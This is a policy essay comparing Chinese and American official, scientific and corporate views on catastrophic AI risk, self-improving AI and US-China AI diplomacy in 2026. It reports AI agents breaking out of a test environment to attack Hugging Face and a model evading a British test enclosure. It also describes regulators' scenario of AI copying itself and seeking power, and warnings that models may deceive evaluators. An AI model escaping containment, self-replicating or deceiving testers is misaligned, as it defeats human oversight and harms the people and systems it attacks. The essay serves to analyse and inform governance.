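Public statements by Chinese scientists are easier to find than polls but harder to interpret. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, argues that experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines but can speak quite freely where the leadership has not yet taken a position. Most of the statements it examines were made on Chinese platforms or at events in China and were not promoted in English, so the speakers were probably not trying to reassure foreigners. The essay acknowledges that some scientists may want to look like members of a global class of visionaries.

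Zeng has made the most detailed case. In a March 2024 interview, he said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. People who build a road over an ants' nest usually have nothing against ants, and a superintelligence could likewise harm humans without hating them. He had told the United Nations Security Council much the same in 2023.

People's Daily published his exchange with one of its commentators, Peng Fei, on 9 January 2026. In the excerpts that China Daily translated, Zeng distinguishes sharply between AGI, which he sees as a tool with broad uses, and superintelligence, which he expects to resemble a living being with its own consciousness. He thinks even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify them. He thinks engineers can manage privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly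 attacking, defending and testing their models. But he doubts that today's main method of teaching models human values, which trains them to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, would work on a superintelligence.

Zeng's remedy is for AI to develop empathy, altruism and moral intuition of its own, which is the most contestable part of his argument. This seems to require AI to be conscious, although the danger he describes does not, since a system could pursue harmful goals without consciousness. A machine that acted on its own moral judgment might also refuse human orders. The remedy would then make people safer only if the machine's judgment were good, and Zeng has not shown how anyone could check that beforehand. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Sanders, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and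 no practical way to do it.

Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, warned in June 2025 that large models would start deceiving people when they were clever enough, and he urged others to take existential risks seriously, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Deception matters because developers judge a model largely by watching how it behaves. That method would fail if a model could recognise a test and behave well only until the test ended.

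MIRI, an American institute that advocates international limits on AI, lists Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua as scientists who have expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. Its evidence for Xue is weaker. It quotes him saying, on the same April 2026 panel, that regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, which doesn't show that he is concerned about superhuman AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, also appears on many lists of concerned Chinese scientists, but the views that Qian reports are about how to reach AGI. In a 2025 speech, Zhang described groups of AI agents that produce a collective intelligence.

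Huang Tiejun's views have changed the most, or are at least the least consistent. Huang, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a machine "superbrain" from surpassing people. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than they are, but admitted that it might be a devil instead of an angel. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the dangers of AGI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that paper confused, partly because it uses "consciousness" to mean several different things.

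Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. By mid-2025 he was saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for investment in dealing with risks to match enthusiasm for development, though his own academy has produced little safety research. His forecast that AGI will arrive around 2045 has changed less.

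Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has backed his words with more of his institution's work. His "AI-45° Law" calls for safety and capability to advance at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph, though there is no agreed unit for measuring safety. But his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a more useful sign of concern than the slogan.

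### Scientists and executives with other priorities

Chinese sceptics disagree with these warnings in several ways, and only some of them doubt that AI is dangerous. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China in the 1970s, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots once machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant neural networks whose behaviour engineers could not explain or reliably predict, and he pointed to deepfake fraud and biased algorithms. He also believes that a machine can't become intelligent without some freedom from human control. Zhang has a commercial interest in the issue, as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safeguards.

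Others object to the priority given to AGI. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI development strategy, says that bringing useful AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's practical development problems with American questions about human and superhuman existence. Both arguments are about priorities, and they would hold even if superintelligence were possible. They are weaker as replies to someone who thinks it is coming soon, because a country can't put off dealing with a catastrophe until it has developed its industry.

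A third objection is that intelligence needs a body. Qian finds that many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come through "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A model takes in sights and sounds, predicts what an action will do, and acts through a robot. The result then becomes new training data. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because a robot learning to stack plates has to physically carry out each attempt, while a program can test thousands of changes to its code overnight. If human-level intelligence requires that kind of physical experience, a sudden intelligence explosion becomes much less likely.

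This objection depends on whether AI research requires a body. Writing code and training models don't involve physical tasks like stacking plates, so a system without a body might still automate the work that produces better systems. Qian describes Chinese laboratories already doing something close to that. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. In February 2026, the company MiniMax claimed that AI generated 80% of its newly committed code. Neither organization used the term "recursive self-improvement" at the time.

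Qian also suspects that each country favours the theory that suits its resources. China has fewer advanced chips but a large robotics industry, while American laboratories have the chips to bet on software. This is a good reason to doubt both theories, though it does not show that either is wrong.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gives a more sympathetic account of the sceptics in Thompson (2026). He says Americans treat each new incident or mathematical breakthrough as a sign that AGI is approaching, while China's leaders assess it without assuming that it is. This could make Chinese leaders better judges of weak evidence, but also slower to notice a pattern. The United States and Europe have sceptics too, including Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, who considers an AI catastrophe far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

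### Self-improvement at Zhipu and Tencent

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and the founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), has spoken more openly about recursive self-improvement than most Chinese company leaders. In July 2026 he announced a two-year plan called "Touch High" in a letter to employees, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("The Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move 'three mountains'") lists the plan's four priorities as long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, complete self-training and safety. Self-training here means that a model writes its own code, prepares its own data and trains itself.

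According to OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* ("What was in the Zhipu CEO's urgent letter"), Tang's letter proposes replacing safety patches added from outside with human ethics, social norms and national law, built into the model's goals as basic axioms. The AI would work for human welfare and be loyal to the country's laws. Tang also promised to spend on the order of ten billion yuan on research into how models work internally, which could help engineers check whether the axioms had become part of the model's goals.

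This is *anquan* in both senses, since the same mechanism would be used to keep the machine safe for people and obedient to the state. Those aims can conflict if a law harms people. Tang also supports open-weight models and argues that AI security comes from openness, not barriers, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model more easily, but they can also retrain it, so Zhipu would have to show that its axioms survive retraining.

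Two announcements in September made the plan more concrete. On the 13th Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising round on its next models and its "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. On the 17th Tang described a small working example. The financial news outlet Yicai summarised it under a headline about a "minimal loop" of recursive self-improvement. An AI agent running on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of adapting a related model to Chinese-made chips. The job took two weeks and made the system 3.2 times faster at processing data. Each completed task could also serve as training material for the agent's successors.

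Tang said full recursive self-improvement was still far off. The task in his example is unusually well suited to automation because engineers can measure processing speed, and his team had built tools that let the agent check its work. A researcher trying to invent a better way of training models has no measure of success that is as quick and reliable.

On the day of Tang's post, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that sets out five stages on the way to full self-improvement. According to CNA, AI at the first stage only carries out improvements that people have designed. It later chooses its own upgrades and decides what it needs to learn, and at the last stage it improves the methods of improvement themselves. Zhipu's example seems to belong near the first stage, since people chose the goal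 and built the checks. The paper gives no timetable, but it calls for verified test environments so that updates are shown to be safe and useful before anyone deploys them.

Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was describing recursive self-improvement as a critical route to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight. Tencent's chief AI scientist was much less dramatic, calling it "a very plain idea" in a remark that jacquesthibs quotes. A researcher can see it that way, because programmers have always used software to write better software. But a plain idea can still lead to a process that no longer needs people, and the fear is about what happens then.

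### Do Chinese companies expect superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies clearly take superintelligence seriously as well as AGI, contrary to the impression that jacquesthibs reports. In his 2025 speech, Wu said that AGI now looked certain and was only a beginning, because AI would go on to become a superintelligence that surpasses people and improves itself. Wu is not a marginal figure, since his company, Alibaba, is one of China's largest technology companies.

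Tang's July letter also goes beyond AGI. Citing a Google DeepMind report, he argues that even if each AI never exceeded human level, the number of copies could grow tenfold a year and reach 100 million after five years, which implies about 1,000 at the start. Together, he says, they would amount to superintelligence. That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic, because the copies could do an enormous amount of work but would share the same blind spots.

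Differing definitions make the impression even harder to test. Tang defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, with the ability to create knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Most people would call that superintelligence. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, which reports that DeepSeek wants to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, defines the term as AI that exceeds human capabilities. Counting how often Chinese executives say "superintelligence" will therefore miss some who expect it but call it AGI.

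The essay *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, which covers Wu's speech, however, describes an AGI "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who talk about AGI constantly without believing in it. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, cites an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles". An executive who uses AGI as a business slogan may not expect AGI or superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe, though he described himself to Thompson as an outlier on this. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and other companies discuss self-improvement on calls with investors.

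The claim is wrong as a general rule about Chinese companies, because at least two major ones have leaders who talk about superintelligence. The beliefs of many others remain unclear. A narrower version holds up better, since Wu and Tang mostly present superintelligence as an achievement to aim for, with safety as an engineering problem along the way, and rarely as a reason to stop. One reason, Chorzempa suggests, is that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on alignment and security. A company that expects someone else to solve the hardest safety problem first can be ambitious about superintelligence without being especially frightened of it. Tang's spending plans suggest that Zhipu does not want to rely entirely on others for this.

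### American insiders, and who can afford to speak

Some Americans who build these systems sound much more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Altman told Axios that models were developing faster than people could anticipate.

American company heads also estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". Amodei has estimated 10% to 25% and Musk around 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently said 10% to 20%, but added that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Some people count only human extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The estimates are useful mainly as a sign of how seriously the speakers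 say they take the possibility.

These speakers also don't represent American AI workers as a whole. Someone who resigns over extinction risk is more likely to make the news than a colleague who thinks the fear is overblown and keeps working. Many engineers in the United States may well hold views similar to Tencent's "very plain idea".

Differences in belief explain part of the contrast with China. The Beijing students answered an anonymous survey on a question with little political content, and far fewer of them saw a threat to humanity than Americans did. Many Chinese researchers also expect a slower route to AGI, through robots and physical experience, and people usually worry less about a danger they think is further away.

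Lack of exposure to the warnings explains little. *Topology of "China AI"* describes an engineer, identified only as H, who leads a project at one of China's largest technology companies. He reads X in the morning and debates on LessWrong, where people have argued about AI catastrophe for years. H is one particularly well-connected man, but engineers like him have clearly read the same arguments as their American counterparts.

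How freely people can speak also matters, and it varies from person to person. Zeng could warn of catastrophe in People's Daily, but he works at a state academy and was warning about superintelligence in general. A company engineer in China who repeated Coxon's warning would be accusing his employer, and perhaps the government that supports it. The most alarmed public voices in China are therefore mostly professors, while in the United States they include people from the laboratories.

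AI companies in both countries have a financial incentive to be optimistic. Zhipu had sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares two days before Tang sent his letter, and investors who had just funded its pursuit of AGI would hardly have welcomed doubts about building it. But American executives also face pressure from shareholders, and some of them still give high estimates of the probability of catastrophe, so commercial incentives alone can't explain the difference between the two countries.

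An anonymous survey of engineers in both countries, with identical questions about extinction and timing, could show how much of the contrast comes from belief. If engineers at Zhipu and Tencent were as frightened as those at Anthropic, their public calm would reflect the risks of speaking more than what they think. Researchers would have to recruit the engineers without their employers' help, and probably without asking for their WeChat IDs.

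## How do the two governments and their official media describe the danger?

In September 2024 Chinese regulators, overseen by the Cyberspace Administration, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. It did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, eventually competing with people for control. Many foreigners assume Beijing dismisses this scenario as science fiction. Over the next two years Chinese official texts returned to the danger several times, though some stressed it more than others and some barely mentioned it. The American government's statements depended much more on what President Trump said in a given week.

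### The regulators' scenario

Each step in the framework's scenario would make an AI harder to stop. Its owner could stop it by cutting the power while it ran only on the owner's computers, but not after it had rented machines elsewhere and copied itself onto them. Western writers on AI risk had made this argument for years, but according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this was the first time China had included an explicit scenario of this kind in such a framework.

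The regulators published an expanded version in September 2025. Reuters reports that its sequence starts with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. This makes the scenario considerably worse, because a government can hope to catch the early signs of gradual progress and react, but a leap might leave no time for that. The 2025 framework also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation that the regulator later put on its website, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, including the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

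Chinese diplomats had talked about control even earlier. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores, if countries kept competing recklessly. In the regulators' scenario, the danger comes from the AI itself rather than from rivalry between governments.

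A framework of principles doesn't by itself oblige a company to change anything. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. Under the guidelines, developers have to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. This would presumably include an agent wiping a company's files by mistake, which is not a threat to humanity. Because "loss of control" can mean either an accident of this kind or AI ending human rule, a rising number of mentions in Chinese documents proves little unless someone checks which meaning the writers intended.

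### Xi's horse

Xi Jinping discussed the danger himself when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the English text that MIRI quotes, he said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always stay under human control. Officials across China repeat Xi's wording, so by saying this he gave every lower-ranking official permission to discuss loss of control.

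Warning was only part of the speech, however. Risk was the second of Xi's four points, and the others concerned openness and innovation, exchange between civilisations, and global governance. He also compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), the horse of Chinese legend that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Xi's horse has a rider, unlike the runaway wild horse in Zhang Jun's 2023 comparison.

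Two days later, a commentator for the *Qiushi* website based an article on the image of the horse. The commentator wrote that stability without speed is stagnation and that speed without stability is recklessness. The risks named in the article were biased algorithms, information bubbles, abuse of personal data and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. In response to the last of these, the commentator pointed to the 5,000 training places that China would offer developing countries over five years. The article did not mention AI escaping human control. MIRI drew on a different part of the speech, summarising it as a warning about that danger, and put it first in its memo on promising signals from China.

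### Whom Beijing blamed for the Hugging Face attack

That same month, these warnings gained a concrete case when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. On 24 July the *Qiushi* website published a comment on the incident, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), under the name Zhong Yan (钟言), probably a pen name. It began by saying that what humanity had long worried about had finally happened.

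Zhong compared the agents to exam candidates who climb out of the room and search the teacher's drawers for the answers. He said they had no malice and simply pursued one goal, removing whatever stood in the way. He illustrated this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth over to making them. Many American safety researchers would accept his conclusion that checking that everything an AI says is safe does not guarantee that what it eventually does will be safe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined.

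Zhong considered loss of control a real risk in general, no longer just science fiction. He cited Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, who also think the risk is real, and Yann LeCun, who considers such fears exaggerated. But he opposed refusing to develop or use AI. He wanted leading companies to proceed prudently and put guardrails on their models, with clear limits on what agents may decide and records of what they do.

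Zhong mainly blamed the United States. He wrote that Europe regulates AI so strictly that it hurts innovation, while America lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety. He presented the attack as proof of his claim about America. One incident is weak proof. It shows that OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but not that a Chinese company running the same test would have contained them. Reuters reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British test enclosure.

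### A security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put very different dangers at the top in September. His essay appeared on 13 September 2026 on the WeChat account of *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), and also in the magazine's eighth issue of the year, according to 經濟通's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), a Hong Kong financial news report. He listed six risks, in this order:

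1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more powerful. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Chinese users leak sensitive data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries use their lead in AI to monopolise it, through blacklists, technology controls and closed systems.
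5. AI outpaces the laws and ethical rules that govern society.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

The list does not include an AI that escapes its makers' control. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke points out that the essay doesn't mention human extinction, although American warnings about it had filled the news that week. She concludes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

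Chen's ranking is not the whole government's. His ministry catches spies and protects the political system, so one would expect his list to start with hostile rumours and cyberattacks. The Cyberspace Administration, which runs the magazine he wrote for, had already published two frameworks that describe loss of control. Still, the essay shows that a minister could write at length about the dangers of AI in September 2026, two months after Xi's speech, without including loss of control.

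The fourth risk is the oddest for an American reader, because Chen counted chip controls among the dangers, while Washington regards its own as protection against dangerous AI in the wrong hands. He argued that such controls split the world's supply chains and stop other countries from improving their technology. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports his remedies as firm Party leadership, better coordination, a platform to supervise AI security and regular guidance for companies and agencies on avoiding risks.

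### An intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

The strongest Chinese statement came on 16 November 2026. According to jacquesthibs, the journal *Qiushi* warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not call for slowing AI development, and others may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy.

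The disagreement arises because *Qiushi* publishes several kinds of writing that differ in authority. Speeches by Xi are policy. An article by a serving official usually reflects his institution's view, or the view it wants the leadership to adopt. Pieces under a pen name may come from a group of writers whom the editors trust to express an approved line. Scholars have more freedom to argue their own views. The name on an article therefore matters almost as much as its content. The website also publishes its own commentary and reprints articles from other outlets, so "*Qiushi* says" in a foreign headline may refer to something that never appeared in the printed journal.

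Other pieces from the same publisher in 2026 varied in their message. In May Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research academy for the telecoms and technology industry, described AI in the journal as a major driver of industrial change and a strategic question for China. In July, two days before Xi's speech, a commentary appeared under the pen name Wen Ping (2026) with the title "Let technology always remain a human tool". A sister journal, *Hongqi Wengao*, went further in June with *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), by Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing. Yang wrote that AI is a tool of production with no will of its own, rather than a mysterious form of digital life or an all-powerful black box. He blamed the panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of the technology, and feared that it could lead to strategic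 mistakes.

Yang's article and the November one are hard to reconcile, though the same Party institution published both within six months. Opinion may have shifted after the Hugging Face attack, or there may be no settled line yet, which would leave editors free to print a range of views.

The idea in the November article was also less new than its reception suggests. A year earlier, regulators had described a sudden leap in intelligence, and the expert commentary on their website had already mentioned human survival. *Qiushi* is a more prestigious outlet and reaches more Party officials. The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump, and Beijing may have wanted American negotiators to notice it, although a Chinese-language theory journal would be an indirect way to reach them.

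If the article had announced a change of policy, its language should have started to appear in leaders' speeches and in articles by lower-ranking officials. That had not happened by early December. On 19 November, Xi reportedly repeated the July formula about human control to Trump. On 1 December, People's Daily carried an article by Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, on how to build a "safe and controllable" system for AI. Zhang quoted Xi's July speech and mentioned loss of control once, in a list that also included false answers, deepfakes and malicious use. Two weeks is a short time for new language to spread, so this is only mild evidence against a change.

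### Trump's guardrails

The United States has no counterpart to *Qiushi*. Trump announces much of his administration's AI policy in remarks to reporters and posts on his social network, and it can be hard to tell which statement is authoritative.

On 13 September, a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology, but said "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never happen, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Asked by reporters whether AI could destroy humanity, he said it wasn't going to happen. He then posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as 24 Chasa's *Тръмп се обяви за човек с високо IQ* ("Trump declared himself a man with a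 high IQ") reports. He also claimed there was a conspiracy against AI data centres and that only China was happy about it.

His allies offered a more developed argument. Vice-President JD Vance found it strange that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it looked like a "Trojan horse". David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned of "regulatory capture", in which big companies help write rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In this account, the danger is a cartel of American companies. But the fact that a company profits from a rule doesn't show whether the hazard behind it exists. Airlines might welcome safety standards because they keep out cheap rivals, even though the standards also prevent crashes.

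Trump's tone softened a little over the autumn. On 29 September he and the heads of the largest technology companies signed an AI safety agreement that provides for internal monitoring of models, independent audits and special committees on company boards, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. The agreement is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). At a rally in Arizona on 14 October he said the technology could become "too super" and people had to keep an eye on it. He told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements, which called for great care. In the same speech he promised to block any "globalist" regulation that might control or stifle it, Interfax-Ukraine reports.

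So he went from denying the danger to admitting an unspecified one, but he still opposed binding rules. The accord resembles Chinese practice. Reuters reports that Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, and the American companies have promised outside audits. But China's regulators have more leverage because of the filing requirement.

Members of Congress have proposed much harsher measures than either government. In September Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence and imprison anyone working on it for twenty years, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on social media for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", Common Dreams reports. She was responding to a warning from Meta's head of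 AI, Alexandr Wang, that humanity might lose control of systems that improve themselves. These proposals are far from being law, but they show that some elected Americans speak of extinction more freely than any Chinese official in these exchanges.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to an official dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), a report by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

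During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments added a channel for handling AI incidents and set the dialogue for November. Their accounts matched on those points but differed on what to call the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. China's statement used the term "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi, like nearly everyone else, seemed to prefer the new name. Xi had not commented on it in public, and his interpreters kept using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, according to the Greek news site reporter.gr, which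 cites the Associated Press.

The State Department has told American diplomats to use "super intelligence" in all their communications. American officials now use the term for AI of any kind, including a chatbot that helps with homework. Bostrom gave it a much narrower meaning in a 1998 paper, where it referred to machines that surpass humanity. A headline about a Chinese-American dialogue on superintelligence therefore doesn't show that the two governments plan to discuss such machines, and American diplomats will need another word if they want to raise that subject.

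Trump also made cooperation sound unlikely when he described the talks. The Chinese "want to stop our progress", he told reporters as Xi went home, and the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said America led by at least a year and was not looking to open its work to China. The two countries can have an incident channel without sharing their work, but Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details were still unsettled two months later.

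Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his account next to Xinhua's, which does not mention the military. The next day Trump said the two had agreed to do some "joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports, but China's official record did not explain what they were.

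The translations of Xi's remark to his fellow president also differ. Rediff has "security risks" and Global Times has "safety risks", because *anquan* can mean either.

Bessent's version would be the more important agreement if it held, because "major military actions" covers much more than Xi and Joe Biden's November 2024 agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But his version rests on one American official's television interview, and neither "major" nor "autonomous" has an agreed meaning. For example, a commander who presses a button to approve targets that an AI has chosen is involved in the decision, but perhaps not meaningfully.

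The two governments were in conflict over chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rules took effect on the day of the meeting, but neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's record of the talks mentioned chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in December, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

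### A technology to govern, or a growing fear

People read the Chinese record in two ways. The first is that Beijing sees AI as a powerful but governable technology, much like electricity. Early in 2026 Xi compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to an essay by 赵明兰 (Zhao Minglan). Electricity has killed many people, and governments responded with wiring codes and inspectors. In People's Daily, Zhang Hongshi proposes similar measures for AI. He wants safety requirements at every stage from a model's development to its retirement, with extra monitoring, audit trails and a human backup for the riskiest systems.

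Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, offered a version of this reading in her October 2025 introduction to Di Dongsheng's *China's AI Strategy*. She contrasted a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" in the United States with a Chinese leadership that seemed to prefer practical uses, mostly in factories and hospitals. But she also called Xi's faith that AI can fix his country's problems "no less messianic".

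The rival reading is that concern about loss of control is growing, and much of the evidence for it comes from MIRI and Sheehan. The frameworks' scenario became more specific between 2024 and 2025, the subject then reached Xi, and later human survival came up in *Qiushi*. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the comparison of AI to electricity. Unlike electricity, the AI in the frameworks' scenario could copy itself elsewhere when someone tries to switch it off, and a regulator who took that scenario literally would want more than inspectors.

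The second reading accurately describes what officials are willing to say, but it is less convincing about what they are willing to do, because the proposed remedies have changed much less than the warnings. In 2026 the remedies still consist mostly of monitoring, assessment and emergency response, and the stop button Zhang Jun proposed in 2023 was blunter than most later ones. The evidence is also lopsided, since advocates of AI safety collect and translate alarming Chinese statements, while few people abroad have a reason to translate an article by a professor who dismisses the alarm.

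The readings are compatible if Chinese leaders believe that loss of control is possible and that good administration can prevent it. Xi's image of a fast and steady horse fits that belief. Officials' actions would test it better than more speeches. For example, if the Cyberspace Administration refused to register a profitable Chinese model because the model had tried to copy itself in a test, that would show officials were willing to give up economic gains because of the danger they describe.

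### Dangers, causes and remedies

| Source | Danger named | Cause blamed | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | AI that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | A sudden leap in the machine's own intelligence | Trusted use and prevention of loss of control |
| Xi, July 2026 | Loss of control, abuse and malicious use | AI's staggering speed of advance | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response, global governance |
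| *Qiushi* website, July 2026 | Agents that break out and attack other systems | Narrow goals and America's market-led policy | Guardrails and clear limits on agents, with continued development |
| Chen, September 2026 | Political subversion, cyberattacks, leaks, technological monopoly | Hostile forces, American models and controls, careless users | Party leadership, a supervision platform, regular guidance |
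| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that threatens human survival | AI goals that conflict with human expectations | No call to slow down |
| Trump and his allies | Losing the lead to China; some "bad elements" in AI | Exaggerated fears, and companies that want rules to suit themselves | Staying ahead, voluntary audits, no "globalist" regulation |
| Sanders and Ansari | Superintelligence beyond human control | AI laboratories that Congress has failed to restrain | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |

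## Does political and economic history explain the difference?

Chinese officials who warn that people could lose control of AI still want their country to develop it quickly, and the Chinese public is far more hopeful about AI than the American public. Many writers explain both facts by the two countries' histories. These explanations are usually plausible, but almost any country's history contains something that could make people welcome or fear a new technology. A historical explanation is more convincing if it also correctly predicts which other countries share these attitudes and how the same public reacts to other new technologies.

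### The lesson that the backward get beaten

According to Asterisk, every Chinese student has to learn how the Qing dynasty shut out the world, missed the industrial revolution and lost wars to European powers and Japan. Chinese histories call the period from the 1840s to 1949 the "century of humiliation". The usual moral drawn from it is 落后就要挨打, "the backward will be beaten", which Mao Zedong adapted in 1956 from a remark by Stalin. *‘The Backward Will Be Beaten’* (Wang, 2020) calls this the most important lesson in how China remembers its past, and argues that it leads people to think of national security as a competition.

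This lesson extends easily to AI policy. Foreign powers beat China because it lacked their machines and weapons. A country with a decisive technological lead could do so again, and AI may well provide that lead. Falling behind is therefore a danger in itself, and anyone who proposes slowing down has to show that AI is more dangerous than the rival. An official who accepts these premises can take loss of control seriously and still refuse to slow down.

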